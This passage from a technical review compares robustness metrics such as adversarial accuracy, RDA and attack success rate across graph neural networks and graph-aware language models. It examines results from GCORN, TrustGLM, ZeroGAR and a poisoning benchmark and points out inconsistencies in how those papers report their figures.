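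They also propose a defence called GCORN. Large weights in a GCN can amplify a small change in the features, so GCORN keeps pushing each weight matrix towards an orthonormal one, which doesn't stretch its input. In the simplest case of a single weight of 0.8, one step of the procedure gives 0.944 and a second gives 0.995. GCORN had the lowest estimated vulnerability of the models they compared on Cora and ogbn-arxiv. These are its accuracies on Cora:

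| | GCN | GCORN |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| With random noise in the features | 68.4% | 77.1% |
| RDA with random noise | 13.6% | 2.2% |
| With a PGD attack on the features | 54.1% | 71.1% |
| RDA with PGD | 31.7% | 9.8% |

Clean accuracy is almost the same for both models, so the usual metrics all favour GCORN.

Expected vulnerability doesn't always reflect such differences. In graph classification tests, Abbahaddou and colleagues found nearly identical values for GCORN and two baselines. Yet on PROTEINS, one of the test datasets, PGD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 73.4% to 56.7% and GCORN's only from 74.1% to 65.4%.

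One lemma states that expected robustness implies worst-case robustness, but its proof shows only that random sampling finds the worst changes no more often than it finds harmful changes in general. An attacker doesn't sample at random. If 0.1% of the changes in the neighbourhood were harmful, 100 random samples would miss all of them about 90% of the time, while an attacker following gradients might find one quickly.

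The theoretical bound behind GCORN is more useful against such an attacker. For changes to features, its proof establishes a limit on how far any permitted change can move the output, and $\gamma$ is that limit divided by $\sigma$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, no permitted change can move the output by more than $\sigma$, so the true vulnerability is zero. If $\gamma$ is 1 or more, the bound is uninformative, because no probability can be higher than 1.

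Abbahaddou and colleagues also applied the smoothing certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues to both models on Cora. For changes to features, GCORN had higher certified accuracy than the GCN at every radius they tested.

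## Language models on graphs: when the metrics disagree

The 18 graph neural networks that Hou and colleagues attacked had clean accuracies within 3.5 points of each other. Models that use a language model to read each node's text can differ far more. In *TrustGLM*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked three such models, whose clean accuracies on Cora were 87.82%, 67.71% and 24.54%. With gaps that large, which model looks most robust can depend on the metric.

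### Three ways to show a graph to a language model

The three models are GraphLLMs, in which a large language model chooses the node's class. They differ mainly in how they encode the graph:

- LLaGA arranges a node's neighbourhood as a tree of fixed shape, with placeholders where a node has too few neighbours, and reads the tree off as a sequence. A small trained network called a projector converts the sequence into input for the language model Vicuna-7B.
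- GraphPrompter runs a GAT on the links around the node. A projector passes the result to the language model Llama 2, which also receives the node's text.
- GraphTranslator encodes the node with GraphSAGE, a graph neural network that keeps a node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours' features. Its language model is ChatGLM-6B.

Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, argue that LLaGA is sensitive to changed links because every position in its input sequence depends on them, while GraphPrompter still has the node's unaltered text. Their tests on CiteSeer support this. When Metattack changed 10% of the edges after training, accuracy fell from 71% to 50% for LLaGA and from 70% to 56% for GraphPrompter, so GraphPrompter did better on adversarial accuracy, absolute drop and RDA.

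### The lowest ASR and the lowest accuracy

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues used two text attacks, HLBB and TextHoaxer. Both replace words in a node's text with similar ones, and both use only the model's predicted class, not its confidence. HLBB keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly mutates, combines and selects them to find the text closest in meaning to the original that the model still misclassifies. TextHoaxer starts from one altered text and adjusts it using vectors that represent the words' meanings. It penalizes large changes and changes to many words.

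These are the results for TextHoaxer on Cora:

| | LLaGA | GraphPrompter | GraphTranslator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.82% | 67.71% | 24.54% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 46.74% | 41.51% | 20.58% |
| Absolute drop | 41.08 points | 26.20 points | 3.96 points |
| ASR | 46.77% | 38.70% | 16.12% |

ASR ranks the three models in the opposite order to adversarial accuracy. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues read GraphTranslator's low ASR as resilience and suggest that richer graph structure protects a model against text attacks. (The 24.19% they quote as its ASR under TextHoaxer is actually the figure for HLBB.) But after the attack, GraphTranslator was right less than half as often as LLaGA. Even before the attack, it did worse than always predicting Cora's most common class, which would score about 30%. TextHoaxer would have had to turn 77% of LLaGA's correct answers wrong to bring it down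 to GraphTranslator's level.

The researchers ran both text attacks on four graphs, and the pattern on Cora held throughout. GraphTranslator had the lowest ASR and the lowest adversarial accuracy in all eight tests. The strongest evidence for its resilience comes from PubMed, where its clean accuracy was 64.10% and HLBB made 11.15% of its correct answers wrong, compared with 25.60% of LLaGA's. GraphTranslator's correct answers were harder to change, but LLaGA was still more accurate after the attack, at 66.23% against 56.95%.

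The explanation for the ranking isn't consistent either. When discussing the text attacks, the researchers describe LLaGA as relying heavily on text, but when they later compare all the attacks, they say its strong graph component makes it more resilient to text attacks.

In these tests, ASR equals RDA because the researchers attacked only nodes that the model had classified correctly, so an attack could not turn a wrong prediction into a right one. They sampled 10% of those nodes and repeated the attack three times. The percentages for Cora fit a test set of 542 papers, of which GraphTranslator classified 133 correctly. If so, each run attacked only about 13 papers for GraphTranslator, compared with 48 for LLaGA. Even if the three samples had no papers in common, the standard error of GraphTranslator's 16.12% would be about 6 points. The gap between its ASRs under the two attacks (24.19%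 and 16.12%) could easily be due to chance.

### An ASR that is too low

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues also attacked the links, using Nettack and local and global versions of PR-BCD. They computed the changes on a surrogate GCN and transferred them to the three GraphLLMs after training.

For these attacks, ASR can't have its usual meaning, which is the share of initially correct nodes that the attack causes the model to misclassify. That share can never be below RDA. Nettack lowered LLaGA's accuracy on Cora from 87.82% to 50.00%, an RDA of 43.07%, but the reported ASR is 41.33%. LLaGA went from 476 correct nodes to 271, so Nettack must have caused errors on at least 205 of the 476, or 43.07%. The same discrepancy appears in five of the 33 results for attacks on links, all for LLaGA.

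The researchers do mention that they compute ASR differently for graph attacks, and write that "the numerator includes all targeted nodes". Taken literally, that would make every ASR at least 100%. They give no formula, but the published figures rule out several possibilities:

- The misclassification rate would be 50% for LLaGA under Nettack, not 41.33%.
- The number of newly broken nodes divided by all nodes can't be higher than clean accuracy. GraphTranslator has an ASR of 39.56% under local PR-BCD and a clean accuracy of 24.54%.
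- The prediction-change rate, the share of all targets whose predicted class changed, is consistent with all 33 results.

The decimals also suggest that the ASR was calculated over all test nodes. LLaGA's 41.33% is 224 out of 542, and no whole number out of 476 gives that percentage. LLaGA's and GraphPrompter's other ASRs on Cora also fit 542 nodes, while GraphTranslator's fit 541, perhaps because one node has no usable prediction. Judging from these numbers, the reported ASR is probably the prediction-change rate.

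If it is right, readers can work out a range for the true ASR. Under Nettack, 224 of LLaGA's predictions changed and the number of correct ones fell by 205. At most nine wrong predictions can then have become right, which puts the true ASR between 43.1% and 45.0%. The same calculation for local PR-BCD on Cora gives the last row of this table:

| | LLaGA | GraphPrompter | GraphTranslator |
|---|---|---|---|
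| Adversarial accuracy | 62.18% | 60.52% | 19.56% |
| RDA | 29.20% | 10.62% | 20.31% |
| Reported ASR | 27.68% | 15.50% | 39.56% |
| Possible range of true ASR | 29.2–30.3% | 10.6–16.6% | 20.3–90.2% |

LLaGA comes first on adversarial accuracy, second on the reported ASR and last on RDA. For LLaGA, the prediction-change rate almost determines the true ASR, because the model had only 66 wrong predictions that could change. The rate gives little information about GraphTranslator's true ASR, because that model had 409 wrong predictions, and its 214 changed predictions could have been mostly correct before the attack, mostly wrong or a mixture.

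The two meanings of ASR also make text attacks and attacks on links hard to compare. On Cora, GraphTranslator's accuracy was 20.58% after the text attack TextHoaxer and 19.56% after the link attack local PR-BCD, a difference of about six papers. Its ASR, however, was more than twice as high under local PR-BCD (39.56%) as under TextHoaxer (16.12%).

### Percentages and percentage points

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues write that Nettack reduced LLaGA's accuracy on Cora by 43.07%. This is the relative drop, and the absolute drop was 37.82 percentage points. The 37.55% drop they report for LLaGA on ogbn-arxiv under global PR-BCD is also relative, and the absolute drop was 27.48 points.

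Elsewhere in the same paper, a percent sign means percentage points. Another attack added class names from an unrelated field to the list in the prompt, which lowered GraphPrompter's accuracy on a graph of computer products from 78.31% to 20.89%. The researchers call this a drop of 57.42%, which is the difference in points. The relative drop was about 73%. The 57.42% can't be compared directly with the 43.07%, which is a relative drop.

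Other papers in this area have similar problems. Olatunji and colleagues describe LLaGA's fall from 0.89 to 0.44 on Cora as a 51% decrease in performance, which is the relative drop. The absolute drop is 45 points. The two numbers are close because LLaGA's clean accuracy was high. GraphTranslator's clean accuracy was much lower, so its numbers differ more. Under local PR-BCD, it lost 5 points on Cora, which is 20% of its clean accuracy.

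### Language models as a source of features

A language model can also supply the features for an ordinary graph neural network, which then does the classification. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* tests this design more thoroughly. It combines each of eight sets of features based on language models with a GCN, a GAT and GraphSAGE, for a total of 24 victim models. For comparison, it also trains the same three networks on "shallow" features, such as word counts.

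The feature sets come from three kinds of method. TAPE, for example, prompts GPT-3.5 to explain a paper's likely subject, then uses a smaller language model to convert the text and the explanation into numbers. TE3L, an OpenAI model, converts text into numbers directly. E5-Large is a smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned for each graph.

They report both adversarial accuracy and RDA, which they call absolute and relative robustness, and describe the two as complementary. In the targeted tests, the attacker could change up to five edges per target before training. The targets were test nodes with more than ten edges, whether or not a model had classified them correctly. The results are averages over five runs.

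Overall, features from language models make graph neural networks both more accurate under attack and less sensitive to it. Under Nettack with five changes, each of the 24 models can be compared with its shallow counterpart on four graphs, for 96 comparisons. Features from language models do better on both metrics in 86 of these, and shallow features do better on both in three. The metrics disagree in the other seven.

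The finding is best supported where clean accuracy was nearly equal. On PubMed, a GCN with shallow features classified 89.49% of the targets correctly before the attack, and the eight GCNs with language-model features scored between 90.02% and 91.20%. After the attack, the shallow GCN scored 70.93% and the others between 78.97% and 84.76%, so the shallow GCN would be the least robust under any reasonable metric.

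The comparison may still somewhat overstate the robustness of the language models. The attacker had no access to the victim models and relied on a surrogate. If the surrogate used shallow features, the attack would probably transfer best to the shallow models, which resemble it most. With TAPE's features, GraphSAGE's accuracy on PubMed fell only from 94.54% to 94.13% when Metattack changed 20% of the edges. Some of that robustness may come from depending very little on the links, but the benchmark lacks the classifier that would help test this, one that uses the language-model features without the links.

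### Where accuracy and RDA part ways

Six of the seven disagreements under Nettack are on Tape-arxiv23, a graph of recent computer science preprints in 40 subject areas, and five of those six involve a GAT. These are some of the GAT's results there:

| Features | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Absolute drop | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 64.26% | 51.77% | 12.49 points | 19.44% |
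| TE3L | 76.62% | 56.68% | 19.94 points | 26.02% |
| E5-Large | 75.88% | 62.28% | 13.60 points | 17.92% |
| ModernBert | 74.51% | 51.09% | 23.42 points | 31.43% |

TE3L has higher adversarial accuracy than the shallow features but a larger RDA. Its lead was 12.36 points on the clean graph and 4.91 points after the attack. Given its clean accuracy, TE3L would have had the higher adversarial accuracy with any RDA below 32.4%. ModernBert, another of the smaller language models, had a similar lead on the clean graph but lost all of it under attack, so the shallow features beat it on every metric. E5-Large is better than the shallow features on adversarial accuracy and RDA but slightly worse on absolute drop.

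TE3L's larger losses don't necessarily mean that it made any particular node easier to attack. Suppose it correctly classified every target that the shallow model did, and that the attack made it misclassify the same 19.44% of those and corrected none of its errors. The rest of its losses would then come from the targets that only TE3L had classified correctly, and the attack would have made it misclassify about 60% of them. That is plausible if those targets were difficult and had small margins. But the averages would be the same if TE3L had lost more of the targets that both models got right.

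Language-model features can also give a better (lower) RDA than shallow features despite lower accuracy both before and after the attack. On Cora, GraphSAGE's accuracy under Nettack fell from 73.78% to 61.83% with ModernBert's features, an RDA of 16.20%, and from 82.07% to 65.46% with shallow features, an RDA of 20.24%.

Metattack produced the same pattern on Tape-arxiv23 as Nettack. When it changed 20% of the edges, five of the eight language-model feature sets gave a GAT both higher adversarial accuracy and a higher RDA than the shallow features did. With LLaMA features, for instance, the GAT had an accuracy of 59.03% after the attack and an RDA of 16.20%, compared with 50.43% and 9.09% with shallow features.

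RDA is a poor way to rank models when an attack is weak. A global attack called PGA had almost no effect on GCNs on PubMed, and most of the differences in RDA were below one percentage point. The GCN with shallow features had the second-best RDA of the nine, −0.01%, but the lowest adversarial accuracy, 86.22%.

RDA will also be wrong if the clean accuracy is wrong. On PubMed, a GCN with E5-Large features scored 84.71% after Metattack. The benchmark lists the model's clean accuracy as 93.06% in one place and 87.15% in another, and the lower figure is probably a copying error. RDA is 9.0% with the first figure and 2.8% with the second.

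### A graph newer than some language models

The researchers included Tape-arxiv23 because a language model may have seen the other graphs' texts, and perhaps their labels, during training. This is called ground truth leakage, and it could make a model score better than it would on new data. All the papers in Tape-arxiv23 are from 2023 or later, whereas GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021.

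Shallow features ranked better on RDA on this graph than on the other three, which could mean that leakage helped the language models on those. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned E5-Large on training sets that took between 0% and 100% of their examples from the test data. More overlap raised adversarial accuracy, but RDA stayed roughly the same, and the advantage over shallow features remained even with no overlap. They concluded that the gains in robustness come mainly from the language-model features.

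The experiment shows again how differently the two metrics can behave. A model that has seen some of the answers is more accurate before and after the attack, so the ratio between the two accuracies may hardly change. If a benchmark reported only adversarial accuracy, the leaked answers would make the model look more robust. RDA is less sensitive to this problem, at least in this experiment.

The experiment is limited evidence about leakage in general. It covers one language model and adds the leaked examples during fine-tuning, which may have a different effect from including them among billions of other texts in the original training. The graph's date also does less to rule out leakage for TE3L, ModernBert and Linq, a third model in the benchmark, because they came out in 2024 and may have been trained on papers from 2023.

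Gains in clean accuracy could explain part of the pattern even if there was no leakage. On the whole test set of Tape-arxiv23, language-model features raised a GCN's clean accuracy by 11 to 17 points, compared with at most 3.4 points on Cora. Models that gain many correct answers have more that an attack can change, and some of the new ones may be easy to change. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gains were at least as large on a graph of Amazon products, where accuracy and RDA agreed in 23 of 24 comparisons under Metattack.

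### Models that do worse than guessing

*ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on graphs the models hadn't been trained on, without any labelled examples. Clean accuracy in this zero-shot setting ranged from 0.27% to 77.15%. The benchmark's main results report accuracy and RDA, but RDA is uninformative when clean accuracy is at the low end of this range.

One of its graphs covers Instagram users in two classes. LLaGA scored 21.33% on it without an attack and 34.86% after the strongest attack on the links, so its RDA was −63.43%. GraphCLIP, which matches nodes to descriptions of the classes, fell from 64.82% to 64.43%, an RDA of 0.60%. LLaGA is much more robust by RDA, even though both its scores are below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. To score that low, it must have systematically picked the wrong class or often given an answer that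 was neither class. An attack can raise such a model's accuracy by disrupting its mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason why accuracy sometimes rises in models of this kind. When an attack corrupts the neighbourhood, the language model may rely more on the node's own text, which the attack doesn't change. That could also have happened here, but it wouldn't make LLaGA a better choice than GraphCLIP.

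Very low clean accuracy can also make RDA high when few predictions change. On a graph of children's books with 24 classes, a medium attack on the links reduced the accuracy of the model OFA from 0.27% to 0.18%. This is an RDA of 33.33%, but a loss of only about 14 correct predictions on a test set of roughly 15,375 nodes. GraphCLIP fell from 21.11% to 17.91%, a lower RDA of 15.2%, but lost about 490 correct predictions.

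LLaGA's results on Cora depend heavily on the setting. In the zero-shot test, its clean accuracy was 14.76%, and an attack that could change five links per node raised it to 16.61%. In the test by Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, Nettack lowered its accuracy from 87.82% to 50.00%. The attacks were different, but LLaGA's clean accuracy in the zero-shot test was already so low that an attack could not reduce it much.
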